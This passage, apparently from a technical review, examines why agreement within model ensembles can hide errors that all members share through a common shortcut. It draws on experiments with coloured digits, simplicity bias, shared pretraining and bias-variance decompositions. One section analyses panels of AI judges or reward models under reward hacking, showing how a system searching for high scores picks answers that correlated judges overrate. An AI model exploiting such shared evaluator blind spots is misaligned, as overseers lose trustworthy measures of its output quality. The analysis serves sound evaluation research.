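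In their 2025 paper on shortcuts, Wimmer and colleagues leave the dispute open. They suggest that ignorance and disagreement arise in different learning situations, and that shortcuts lead to disagreement. They reason that only one relation between inputs and labels is true, so when members have learned conflicting rules, at most one can be right and the others must have picked up misleading patterns.

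They tested this on MNIST, a standard dataset of greyscale handwritten digits. They pooled the digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9) and trained on 10,000 class-balanced images. In one version of the data, they coloured whole images red, green or blue according to the class. In another, they added a single pixel in the class's colour to the top left corner. They did this to 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images and left the rest grey. The colour never indicated the wrong class, so these percentages describe how often the shortcut was available in training.

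Each ensemble consisted of three small networks with one convolutional layer, trained for 25 epochs (passes through the data). The researchers averaged the results over three runs. They tested the ensembles on grey zeros, which were absent from the training data and belong to none of the three classes. They divided all estimates by log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, so that the highest possible value was 1. Three members reach that value only if each gives probability 1 to a different class.

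When 95% or 100% of the training images were fully coloured, measured disagreement on the zeros was close to 1 and the aleatoric term was close to 0. The effect was weaker when half the images were coloured. Single pixels also caused disagreement, but less, and only when nearly all the images had them. Without a shortcut, both terms varied widely from one zero to the next, and few zeros led to full disagreement.

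Wimmer and colleagues also measured accuracy on grey images of the digits 1 to 9, which have a correct answer but no colour to reveal it.

| Shortcut in the training images | Accuracy after 5 epochs | Accuracy after 25 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 97% |
| Whole image coloured, in 50% of images | 86% | 95% |
| Whole image coloured, in 95% of images | 62% | 67% |
| Whole image coloured, in 100% of images | 44% | 41% |
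| One coloured pixel, in 50% of images | 72% | 87% |
| One coloured pixel, in 95% of images | 68% | 67% |
| One coloured pixel, in 100% of images | 57% | 68% |

Guessing would give 33%, so the networks that saw only coloured images had learned very little about digit shapes. The networks trained with a pixel in every image seem to have learned more, which may be why they disagreed less about the zeros. But the pixel results varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 11 percentage points for the last two rows after 25 epochs.

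The same zeros were equally unfamiliar to all of these ensembles. If a user had treated measured disagreement as a warning about out-of-distribution inputs, the ensembles that had learned least about digits would have given the clearest warnings. As Wimmer and colleagues note, the evidence from the ensemble trained without a shortcut would have been rather weak.

The members generally disagreed less about the grey digits 1 to 9 than about the zeros, which suggests that they had learned something about shape. Disagreement was still high among the networks trained only on fully coloured images.

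### Ensemble size and training time

With five members instead of three, full colour still caused strong disagreement. The single pixel again caused more disagreement than training without a shortcut, but clearly less than full colour. Five members choosing among three classes can split no more evenly than 2–2–1, which gives an average forecast of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and a normalised disagreement of 0.96. As an ensemble grows, some members become more likely to give the same answer, so results from three members on a three-class task probably show disagreement at its most extreme.

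The estimates also changed during training. When every training image had the coloured pixel, the members first disagreed about the zeros, then began to agree again in later epochs. Wimmer and colleagues call this "a sort of model collapse". Average accuracy on grey digits rose from 56% to 68% between epochs 15 and 20, so some of the networks may have been learning more about shape, but the standard errors are too large to be sure. Someone who stopped training earlier would have reported much more disagreement from the same networks and data.

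### Only the least confident fifth

Wimmer and colleagues write that the members fully disagreed on virtually all of the zeros when every training image was fully coloured. The figures aren't enough to confirm this because they show only the 20% of predictions with the least confidence.

The figures look much the same whether the members contradict each other about every zero or guess independently. Suppose that three members each pick one of three classes at random for every image, with complete confidence. All three answers differ in 6 of the 27 equally likely combinations, or 22% of the images, which is enough to fill the least confident fifth with maximal disagreement. Exactly two members agree on another 67% of the images, and all three agree on the remaining 11%.

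The difference between training with and without a shortcut is more reliable because the researchers selected the least confident fifth in the same way for every data set.

### A missing cue and a misleading cue

Wimmer and colleagues interpret the conflict as a sign that the members learned different rules. But the zeros were grey, so the test images lacked the colour the networks had relied on. Three networks could have learned the same rule (red means 1 to 3, green means 4 to 6, blue means 7 to 9) and still disagree about a grey image, because the rule doesn't cover grey and each network extrapolates differently.

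The accuracies support this explanation. If one of the three members had learned the shapes perfectly and the other two guessed at random with complete confidence, the ensemble would classify about 63% of the grey digits correctly, counting three-way ties as right a third of the time. The ensembles trained only on fully coloured images reached 41%. In most runs, then, probably no member had learned the shapes well and all three shared the colour shortcut. This is an inference, as Wimmer and colleagues did not examine which cue each member used.

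Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a formula for a similar situation. If each member fits the training data exactly but the data don't determine the prediction for a new input x, the variance between the members' predictions is

α²‖Px‖².

Here α is the scale of the members' random initial weights, and P keeps only the part of x that lies in directions the training data don't constrain. Training doesn't change the weights in those directions, so each member keeps its random starting values there. Doubling α would quadruple the variance without changing what the members learn from the data. The formula describes an idealised form of training and can't predict the numbers for the digit networks, but it shows how members can disagree about an input without having learned different things from the data.

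Testing whether the members share a shortcut would require images in which the cue is present and misleading, such as a red 5, since red stood for the digits 1 to 3 in training. The cow on the beach is a similar case, because sand indicates a camel, whereas a cow in front of a blank wall would correspond to the grey digits. Wimmer and colleagues did not test images with a misleading colour, so the table below is a prediction. It assumes, for simplicity, that each member uses only one cue and gives probability 1 to its answer. Disagreement is in bits, without normalisation.

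| Cues used by the three members | Disagreement on a red 5 | Disagreement on a grey 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, colour, colour | 0 (all answer "1 to 3") | Anything from 0 to 1.58 |
| Colour, colour, shape | 0.92 | Anything from 0 to 1.58 |
| Shape, shape, shape | 0 (all answer "4 to 6") | 0 (all answer "4 to 6") |

Members that share the colour shortcut can disagree on the grey 5 as much as members that use different cues, but on the red 5 they agree on the wrong class. Only members that use different cues disagree on the red 5. An experiment with red 5s could therefore show whether the conflict in the digit study came from different rules or from a missing cue. The experimenter would still need the true label, because disagreement is zero whether the whole ensemble relies entirely on colour or entirely on shape.

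Real networks can also combine cues. The networks trained with half of the images coloured reached 95% accuracy on grey digits, so they had learned shape, and they may have used colour as well. For such a network, a red 5 contains evidence for two classes. If each member split its probability between the two classes, the conflict would appear in the aleatoric term, and disagreement could be low even though no member was confident.

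Wimmer and colleagues do not equate disagreement with shortcut learning. They accept that contradictory data can also make models disagree, and that a shortcut shared by all the models may cause no disagreement, as would happen with the red 5.

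## When do all the models learn the same shortcut?

All members of an ensemble tend to learn the same shortcut when it is much easier to learn than the other cues. Researchers have tested this with pictures in which a cue is present but indicates the wrong label, a kind of picture the coloured-digit study lacked.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. It often helps, because a simple rule that fits the training data is likely to work on new data from the same source. But it can lead training to the same shortcut from almost any random start.

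In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets with several cues that each predict the label perfectly. They defined a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. For the simplest cue, one straight piece separates the positive examples from the negative ones. For a more complex cue, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces. The trained networks used the simplest cue and ignored the rest.

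The same thing happened with images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. The networks did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the digits between images, but their predictions hardly changed when the photographs were shuffled instead. A network that relies on the digit in this way is as confident about a zero joined to a truck as about a zero joined to a car.

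In synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest cue even when a rule based on it could reach at most 95% accuracy and each complex cue allowed 100%. Averaging several networks did not solve the problem. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that do use the photographs.

### Colour beats shape

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) is an early controlled study of which cue networks rely on. It used simple images of triangles, squares and ellipses that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training set these four cues always changed together, so any one of them was enough to predict which of three labels an image had.

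Each test image combined cues that went with different labels in training. For example, if small objects had label 1 in training, triangles had label 2 and blue objects had label 3, a network's answer for a small blue triangle shows which cue it uses. The researchers scored each network once for every cue, counting an answer as correct if it matched that cue's label.

Three very different architectures scored near 100% for colour. Two of them, a plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer, scored about 33% for each of the other cues, which is what a network that uses only colour would get by coincidence. The third, a ResNet, also made some use of size, shape and orientation. The results varied little over ten random initialisations. When the researchers left colour out of the set of predictive cues, the networks used size instead.

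Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, where the cues were ethnicity, gender and age. Networks generally relied on ethnicity over gender, and gender over age, but none of the three fully explained how well the networks did on ordinary test pictures. The researchers suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled. Mixed images can't reveal such a cue, because they only test the cues that the experimenter chose to vary.

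The study did not measure disagreement, but an ensemble whose models use only colour would agree on the small blue triangle, just as it would on a red 5 in the coloured-digit task. Combining different architectures would not have helped much, because they shared the preference for colour.

### How much of parameter space each solution fills

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for colour by how many settings of a network's weights produce each solution. Some settings solve the training task by colour and others by shape. If the colour-based settings fill far more of the space of possible weights, training from a random start is more likely to reach one of them.

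Theory gives a reason to expect this. If one picks a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function f is at most about

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b are constants. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the researchers instead looked for the smallest ResNet that could memorise the labels for each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This matches the order in which the ResNet preferred the cues.

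They also tested the weight space directly by training networks to use a particular cue, using data that contained every combination of cues. They then disturbed the weights and retrained the networks on the data in which the cues changed together. Networks that relied on colour continued to do so even after large disturbances, while those that relied on other cues gradually switched to colour.

This evidence supports the explanation but does not fully establish it. The formula is only an upper bound, so it implies that complex functions are rare, but not that every simple function is common. It also describes randomly chosen weights, whereas training moves the weights in a particular direction. In the disturbance test, shape was more stable than size, although the ResNet had relied more on size.

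*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off as a problem of storing the training labels in as few bits as possible. Some of the bits state the rule, and the rest correct its mistakes. If the colour and shape rules both make no mistakes, the shorter one needs fewer bits in total. If the shape rule takes 900 more bits to state, it needs fewer bits in total only when correcting the colour rule's mistakes would take more than 900 bits.

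### Shortcuts that are merely common

In most real data, a shortcut agrees with the label often but not always. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for shortcuts, 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures have water behind them. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses this situation for linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. It assumes that the data form clusters, with the shortcut present in the large clusters and absent or misleading in the small ones.

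During training, the error in each independent direction shrinks in proportion to

e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and λ measures how strongly the data vary in that direction. Large clusters give their directions a larger λ, so the network learns the shortcut first.

The shortcut also keeps more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size

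w = πm / (s + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and s is the average variance within clusters. Take two large clusters that each hold 45% of the data and two small ones that each hold 5%, all with m = 1. If s is 0.25, the weights are 0.64 for the large clusters and 0.17 for the small ones. If s is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. With no variance at all they are equal, so the imbalance depends on how scattered the data are as well as on how common the shortcut is.

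In this setting, only one linear predictor minimizes squared loss. Networks that reach it from different random starts therefore compute the same function, and an ensemble of them has no disagreement on any input. Young points out more generally that disagreement is lower than the true epistemic uncertainty when the training objective determines the predictor.

Real networks have more freedom than the linear model Lim and colleagues used. They list that model and the simple clusters among their limitations, and their result about learning speed also assumes infinitely wide networks. Still, they found a similar pattern in a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities, where the shortcut labels were better aligned with the directions the network learns fastest. However, they identified those labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so the test was not entirely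 independent of what the network had learned.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose each of five members independently learns the shortcut with probability 0.95. The probability that all five learn it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If each member's probability is 0.5, the probability that all five learn it is only about 3%.

| Probability that one member picks the shortcut | Probability that all five do | Members needed for a 90% chance that at least one does not |
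|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 45 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 230 |

If the members are confident, one that disagrees with the rest is enough to raise a warning. When four members are certain that the cow on the beach is a camel and the fifth is certain it is a cow, measured disagreement is 0.72 bits. Five fully confident members choosing between two labels can only produce 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) makes the related point that some combinations of the two terms are impossible when the aleatoric term is low.

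We can't easily tell which row of the table applies in practice. Even if all ten of Scimeca and colleagues' runs with one architecture relied on colour, the underlying probability of a run doing so could still be as low as 0.74 at the usual 95% confidence level. Five independent ensemble members would then all rely on colour only 22% of the time. Ten runs can therefore show a strong preference for colour without showing that a larger ensemble would be unanimous.

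### Why shared pretraining breaks the calculation

The calculation also assumes that each member learns its cue independently of the others, which is doubtful when they all start from the same pretrained model. If pretraining has made one cue especially easy to use, every member is more likely to learn that cue.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, give a simple inequality for errors on a given input. Let q be the probability that a member fails, which depends on the pretrained model it starts from. If k members share one pretrained model and are otherwise independent, the probability that they all fail is the average of qᵏ over possible pretrained models. If each member has its own, it is the average of q, raised to the power k. The first is never smaller than the second:

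E[qᵏ] ≥ (E[q])ᵏ.

The same algebra applies to learning a shortcut. Suppose there are two equally likely pretrained models, and each member learns the shortcut with probability 0.9 if it starts from one and 0.1 if it starts from the other. The average probability is 0.5, so five members with separately drawn pretrained models would all learn the shortcut about 3% of the time. If they shared one pretrained model, they would all learn it about 30% of the time.

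Cohen and colleagues also distinguish failures due to the random seed from failures due to the training sample. New seeds help if many of them would lead to the right answer with the same training data, but they help little if the data lack the necessary examples. If one picture in a thousand shows a cow on sand, a training set of a thousand pictures has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case no member of the ensemble is trained on one. Training the members on separate samples makes their failures independent, but if the source never produces cows on sand, none of the samples will contain one.

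Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much diversity shared training removes. They trained small language models that predict text one character at a time, made copies partway through, and continued training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. They then compared the copies with models trained separately from the start. The share of the difference between predictions that was lost was approximately

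0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

By this formula, sharing the first tenth of training removes 31% of the difference between copies, and sharing half removes 63%. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices, copies made late in training differed only a quarter to half as much as copies in which all the weights kept training.

*Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) describes how fine-tuned copies of BERT tend to stay close to their starting weights, so combining them brings only a marginal improvement. Similarly, de Jong and colleagues found that disagreement stayed small in an ensemble fine-tuned from one set of pretrained weights. These studies compared predictions, weights or accuracy, but did not test which cues the models used.

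### Disagreement in larger models

Even networks that share no pretraining tend to disagree less as they grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and made the networks progressively wider. Accuracy stayed about the same, but measured disagreement fell, both on familiar digits and on pictures of clothing and house numbers, which were not in the training data. Yet disagreement became slightly better at separating clothing from digits. With wider networks, a user who flags inputs above a fixed level of disagreement would catch fewer unfamiliar inputs, but one who ranks inputs by disagreement would lose nothing in this test.

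Kirsch's proposed explanation starts from ensembles of ensembles. He took 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, divided them into groups, averaged the forecasts within each group and measured the disagreement between the groups. As the groups became larger, their averages became more alike and the disagreement shrank. It had not disappeared from the networks, because

disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups.

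As groups get larger, disagreement moves from the first term on the right to the second. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may work as an "implicit ensemble" that averages many internal parts to produce its answer. Comparing several wide networks would then be like comparing several large groups, and most of the disagreement would be hidden inside each network.

To test this, Kirsch extracted ten sub-models from a single wide digit network by selecting different subsets of its weights. He chose the subsets to differ as much as possible while still fitting the training data. The sub-models recovered much of the disagreement found in an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. But the entropy of their combined prediction was worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

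Kirsch also divided large pretrained vision models into sub-models by reading separate predictions from different parts of the image. With the ResNet models, disagreement between these predictions was generally better than the original model's entropy at identifying images to reject, but calibration was worse. He says the results fit his hypothesis but don't prove it. Removing weights may instead damage the digit network in different ways, creating disagreement that the intact network never contained.

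Kirsch connects his hypothesis to the theory of infinitely wide networks, where he says all random starts lead to the same function. This holds only if the networks start with the same outputs, for example zero. Otherwise their random starts can still make them disagree, as in Young's formula.

Larger models may disagree less because more of them are right, not because they share more shortcuts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split language models' avoidable error into a part that averaging the models removes, which appears as disagreement, and a part that remains. In one family, where models of the same size differ only in their random seed, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the first part by 31% and the second by 42%. Disagreement therefore falls but makes up a larger share of the avoidable error. This result depends on an uncertain estimate of how much error is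 unavoidable. It also describes average performance on web text, so we can't infer from it what happens when a particular shortcut fails.

### A cue that people would not notice

Someone looking through cow photographs may notice that they all contain grass, but is unlikely to notice the traces that a camera or file format leaves in the pixels. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that vision encoders, the pretrained networks that turn pictures into features for other systems, can use these traces as shortcuts. This is possible because certain subjects tend to be photographed with certain camera settings. In a large collection of web images, for example, photographs with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land.

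In one experiment, researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied how often the class's training pictures used that setting rather than a random one. As the link between class and compression became stronger, the network did worse on the original test pictures but better on test pictures with the same link. Testing only on held-out pictures prepared like the training data would therefore have hidden the problem. The network also became better at predicting the make of the camera, although the researchers had changed only the compression.

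In another experiment, the researchers used real camera data to select three sets of 6.4 million captioned images in which the link between subject and camera settings was strengthened, natural or weakened. They tested whether encoders trained on these sets could pick out, from several candidates, a photograph of the same subject taken by a different type of camera, such as a smartphone instead of a digital camera. The stronger the link in training, the more the result depended on which type of camera had taken the wrong candidates.

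Encoders trained without labels or captions, such as the DINO family, were less sensitive to these traces. Blurring training pictures, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale also reduced sensitivity. The researchers added a layer to existing encoders and trained it to hide the compression setting, which reduced sensitivity to other camera and processing traces too.

Stojnić and colleagues did not measure disagreement in ensembles. But classifiers that use the same encoder all receive the same traces, so a change of camera could mislead them together, and someone looking at the pictures would have no reason to test for this.

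### What favours different cues

The clearest condition for models to learn different cues is that several cues are about equally easy to learn. Shah and colleagues found that ensemble members relied on different cues when the cues were equally simple, and made the same errors when one cue was simpler. Scimeca and colleagues' results agree with this, since colour was much simpler than the alternatives and models trained from different random starts relied on it.

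More varied training also appears to lead to more varied errors. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared image models with similar accuracy and found that their errors became less correlated as their training methods became more different. Combining the most different models gave the best results. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) found that models pretrained on different data were more likely to fail on different inputs than models pretrained on the same data, but combining them brought no significant extra improvement.

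The studies measured errors, so they don't establish that these models used different cues. Two models can use the same cue and still make different errors if one detects it more reliably. Models with different training methods can also share a shortcut if it is easy enough to learn, as the three architectures did with colour.

The number of training pictures with conflicting cues should also matter. On Marty and colleagues' account, a few cows on sand may not justify the more complex shape rule, but many would. Near the point where neither rule has a clear advantage, models with different random starts might learn different cues, and disagreement between them would be highest. One could test this prediction by gradually adding pictures with conflicting cues to the training set.

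Wimmer and colleagues measured disagreement in their one-pixel ensembles, which came to agree late in training, but they did not record which cues the models used. Scimeca and colleagues recorded the cues without measuring disagreement. An experiment that recorded both on pictures with conflicting cues would show how often a shared shortcut leaves an ensemble unanimous.

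## Can the models' outputs alone reveal an error they share?

If every member of an ensemble has learned the same shortcut, neither their disagreement nor any other statistic computed from their outputs alone can reveal the error they share. Detecting it requires an independent source of truth or an assumption about what the truth looks like. Splitting the members' expected error into parts shows why.

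### Noise, bias and variance

Imagine training a model over and over, each time with a new random seed and a new training set from the same source. The model predicts a number y, and its prediction for one particular input is f̂. The expected squared error on that input is

E[(y − f̂)²] = σ² + (f − f̄)² + Var(f̂).

Here f is the true average of y for that input, σ² is the variance of y around f (the noise), and f̄ is the average prediction over all possible training runs. The statistical bias is f̄ − f, the error that remains after this averaging. The last term is the variance of the predictions between runs.

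Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, use a more general version of this formula that also covers log loss. They count the noise as aleatoric uncertainty, and the bias and variance together as epistemic uncertainty. They criticize ensembles and similar methods for capturing only part of the variance and none of the bias.

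Let y be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. Suppose each run learns either the shape rule or the background rule. For the cow on the beach, the shape rule gives 1 and the background rule gives 0.

| Share of runs that learn the background rule | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
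| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The variance peaks when half the runs learn the shortcut. As more runs learn it, the variance falls while the error keeps rising, until the error is entirely bias. Comparing an ensemble's members gives an estimate of the variance, but computing the bias requires f, which is unknown when the model is needed.

Even the variance estimate is incomplete, because the variance has two sources:

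Var(f̂) = average variance between seeds on the same data set + variance between data sets.

The members of a standard deep ensemble share one data set, so comparing them reveals only the variance that comes from randomness in training. Suppose half of all possible training sets contain enough cows on sand that every member learns the shape rule, while the other half contain none, so every member learns the background rule. The true variance is 0.25, but the members of any single ensemble all agree, so its estimate is 0.

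Jiménez and colleagues measured how much variance a deep ensemble misses when predicting the logarithm of New York taxi trip durations. They divided about 1.2 million trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The predictions of these 500 networks had an average variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the random seeds. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips gave an estimate of 0.0083, or 64% of the total. Training each member on a different random 60% of that sample did not raise the estimate (0.0082), since resampling cannot add trips that the sample lacks.

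### When bias looks like noise

Sometimes bias does affect the estimates, but under the wrong name. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with the curve

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of x². Between x = 0 and x = 0.4 the curve swings through more than seven full cycles with very little noise. Further right it is smooth but noisy. Each network in their ensemble outputs a predicted value f̂ and an estimate s of the noise variance, and training minimises the average of

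(y − f̂)² / (2s) + (ln s) / 2.

For a given f̂, the best s is the average squared miss, which is

s = σ² + (f − f̂)².

Errors from noise and from fitting the wrong curve therefore raise s in the same way. At x = 0.2, the true noise variance is 0.0016. If the prediction there is off by 0.5, the best-scoring s is about 0.25, more than 150 times the true variance.

The networks failed to follow the curve's swings on the left in much the same way, so their predictions stayed close together. The ensemble overestimated aleatoric uncertainty there and underestimated epistemic uncertainty. With 100 training points, the variance between members averaged 0.007 over the whole range, a spread of about 0.08, while the average bias was 0.147. The networks had not yet learned the curve on the left, but a user would have concluded that the region was noisy and that there was little more to learn about it.

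The taxi data give weaker support. The ensemble's average noise estimate was within 0.0004 of a reference value of about 0.12, although the gap was wider where the bias was high. The reference value also came from networks, which were trained on all 1.2 million trips, so any bias they shared with the ensemble would count as noise in both estimates.

### A shortcut that leaves no residual

Bias can be mistaken for noise only if the networks make errors on some of their own training points, and a shortcut that fits the training data perfectly produces no such errors. If all members rely on such a shortcut, the bias for the cow on the beach is as large as it can be, while the aleatoric term and measured disagreement both stay close to 0.

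This is worse for the user than the sine curve example. There, the total uncertainty was at least high where the predictions were bad, so a user who looked only at the total would have had a warning.

If the background matches the label in only 95% of the training pictures, members that use only the background do best by giving a probability of 0.95 to the animal that usually appears with it, and the aleatoric term rises to 0.29 bits. But it rises by the same amount for a cow in a pasture and a cow on a beach, so it doesn't help anyone decide which picture to check. A flexible network may also memorise the exceptions, in which case the term falls back to zero.

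### Judges that make the same mistake

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse shared errors in panels of judges, meaning language models or reward models that score the answers of another model. Judge j gives an answer the score

r_j = q + b_j + e_j,

where q is the answer's true quality, b_j is a constant offset for that judge on that question, and e_j is an error that varies from answer to answer. Disagreement here means the variance of the scores around their average, which plays the role that the entropy formula plays for classifiers.

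Two judges' errors can be plotted as a point in a plane. Errors of (1, 1) lie on the diagonal, and the judges agree perfectly although their average is off by 1. With errors of (1, −1), which lie at right angles to the diagonal, the judges disagree but their average is exactly right. Every other pair combines these two directions. For example, (3, 1) is (2, 2) plus (1, −1). Averaging the scores cancels the (1, −1) and keeps the (2, 2), while disagreement depends only on the (1, −1). The same holds for any number of judges, with the diagonal as the direction in which all their errors are equal.

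Suppose each of J judges has an error variance of 1, every pair of errors has correlation ρ, and the offsets are the same for all judges. Then

error variance of the average score = 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J,

expected disagreement = (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

For ten judges with a correlation of 0.8, the first formula gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and the second gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

| Correlation between ten judges | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges |
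|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two middle columns always add up to 1. Among panels whose judges are equally accurate individually, the one whose judges disagree least therefore has the least accurate average. Adding judges barely helps when the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.25 independent ones.

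Disagreement is still informative if the size of the judges' errors changes but the correlation between them stays the same. When the variance of each judge's error doubles, the error of the average and the disagreement both double, so disagreement is higher on the harder answers. A shared shortcut breaks this relationship because it causes no error on most inputs and the same error in every judge on the rest.

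Real reward models share errors, and these errors do more damage when a system searches for high scores. If a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from a panel of judges, it will tend to pick one that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overstatement, apart from the constant offset, is at most √(2v ln K), where v is the error variance of the average score. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. With 32 answers and ten judges, this limit is 0.8 if the judges' errors are uncorrelated and 2.4 if their correlation is 0.8.

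### Relabelling error as quality

Suppose every judge scores answer A 8 and answer B 4. Those may be the true qualities. But the true qualities could also be 5 and 7, with every judge overrating A by 3 and underrating B by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, but the better answer is A in the first and B in the second.

Afrin and Shihab turn this into a general proof. Take any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Add it to the quality of each answer and subtract it from every judge's error:

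(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j.

The substitution changes the error that all the judges share by h, but it doesn't change any score or anything calculated from the scores, such as their average, their disagreement or the correlations between judges. (h must average zero so that constant errors stay in the offset b_j, as the model specifies.) A larger panel doesn't help because the same substitution works for each new judge.

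The proof doesn't rule out using extra assumptions to find a shared error. Someone who knows that a digit's colour has nothing to do with its value can recolour a 5, see the ensemble's answer change, and conclude that the ensemble uses colour. The outputs alone would not justify that conclusion, since they don't establish that colour is irrelevant. The proof also covers only scores, so examining a model's weights or internal activations could still reveal a shortcut.

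### How good must an outside check be?

The other solution is an external anchor, a source of truth independent of the models, such as a new label or an exact check. An exact anchor gives q, and subtracting q from the scores reveals the common error directly. But most anchors have errors of their own. If an anchor gives q + η instead of q, every judge's calculated error includes −η, which looks exactly like an error they all share.

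In the earlier example, the average of the ten uncorrelated judges has an error variance of 0.10. If the anchor's error is independent of theirs and has a variance of 0.50, the average will appear to have an error variance of 0.60. Disagreement among the judges remains 0.90, so it can't be used to tell that the extra 0.50 comes from the anchor.

Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two anchors. They calculate the judges' errors once against each anchor and take the covariance between the two sets of results. The anchors' errors cancel out on average if they are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. In simulations with a true value of 0.625, the two-anchor estimate stayed within 0.002 of that value at every noise level.

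It is hard to guarantee that an anchor's errors are independent of the judges' errors. If the anchor overrates the same answers as the judges, subtracting its score hides the shared error and makes the panel look better than it is. Two learned anchors from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A panel's apparent error on the open-ended prompts would therefore depend heavily on which anchor is used.

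A good anchor also has to cover many examples. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify an upper limit on the error variance for mathematics problems, using exact answer checking and a reward model as the two anchors. With 80 pairs of answers, the median estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the limit was useless. They calculate that reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

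### When agreement predicts accuracy

The identification limit seems to conflict with a finding from ordinary image classification. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang et al., 2021) found that a network's average error rate is often close to the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree. The disagreement rate can be measured without labels.

If an ensemble is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, the rate at which its networks disagree matches their average error rate. Suppose 70% of networks call a certain kind of picture a cow and 30% call it a camel, and 70% of such pictures really are cows and the rest camels. A randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the same calculation gives the probability that two randomly chosen networks disagree. Calibration is an extra assumption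 that connects the outputs to the truth. Without it, the two rates can differ completely. If every network calls every beach cow a camel, the networks never disagree on those pictures but are always wrong.

Disagreement between networks matches their error rate less closely when they share a training set. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, networks trained on different samples had an error rate of 68.2% and disagreed on 69.8% of the test pictures. Networks trained on the same sample, differing only in their initial weights, had almost the same error rate, 68.1%, but disagreed on just 59.5%. The test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so disagreement can fall below the error rate even without a change of distribution.

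Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular on new data. Checking whether disagreement matches the error there means checking calibration on that data, which requires the labels the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They also found that deep ensembles become less well calibrated as their members disagree more, even on familiar data.

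### Can the spread be trusted locally?

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies to Jiménez and colleagues that the spread of an ensemble "locally can be trusted" if the ensemble is epistemically calibrated. To check this for a two-label problem, one groups inputs by the set of forecasts the members give. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if the average forecast in every group equals the actual frequency of the label in that group.

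Hoarau proves that this is the same as requiring the variance of the forecasts to equal their average squared distance from the actual frequency. If φ is a member's forecast, μ the average forecast and r the actual frequency in the group, then

E[(φ − r)²] = Var(φ) + (μ − r)².

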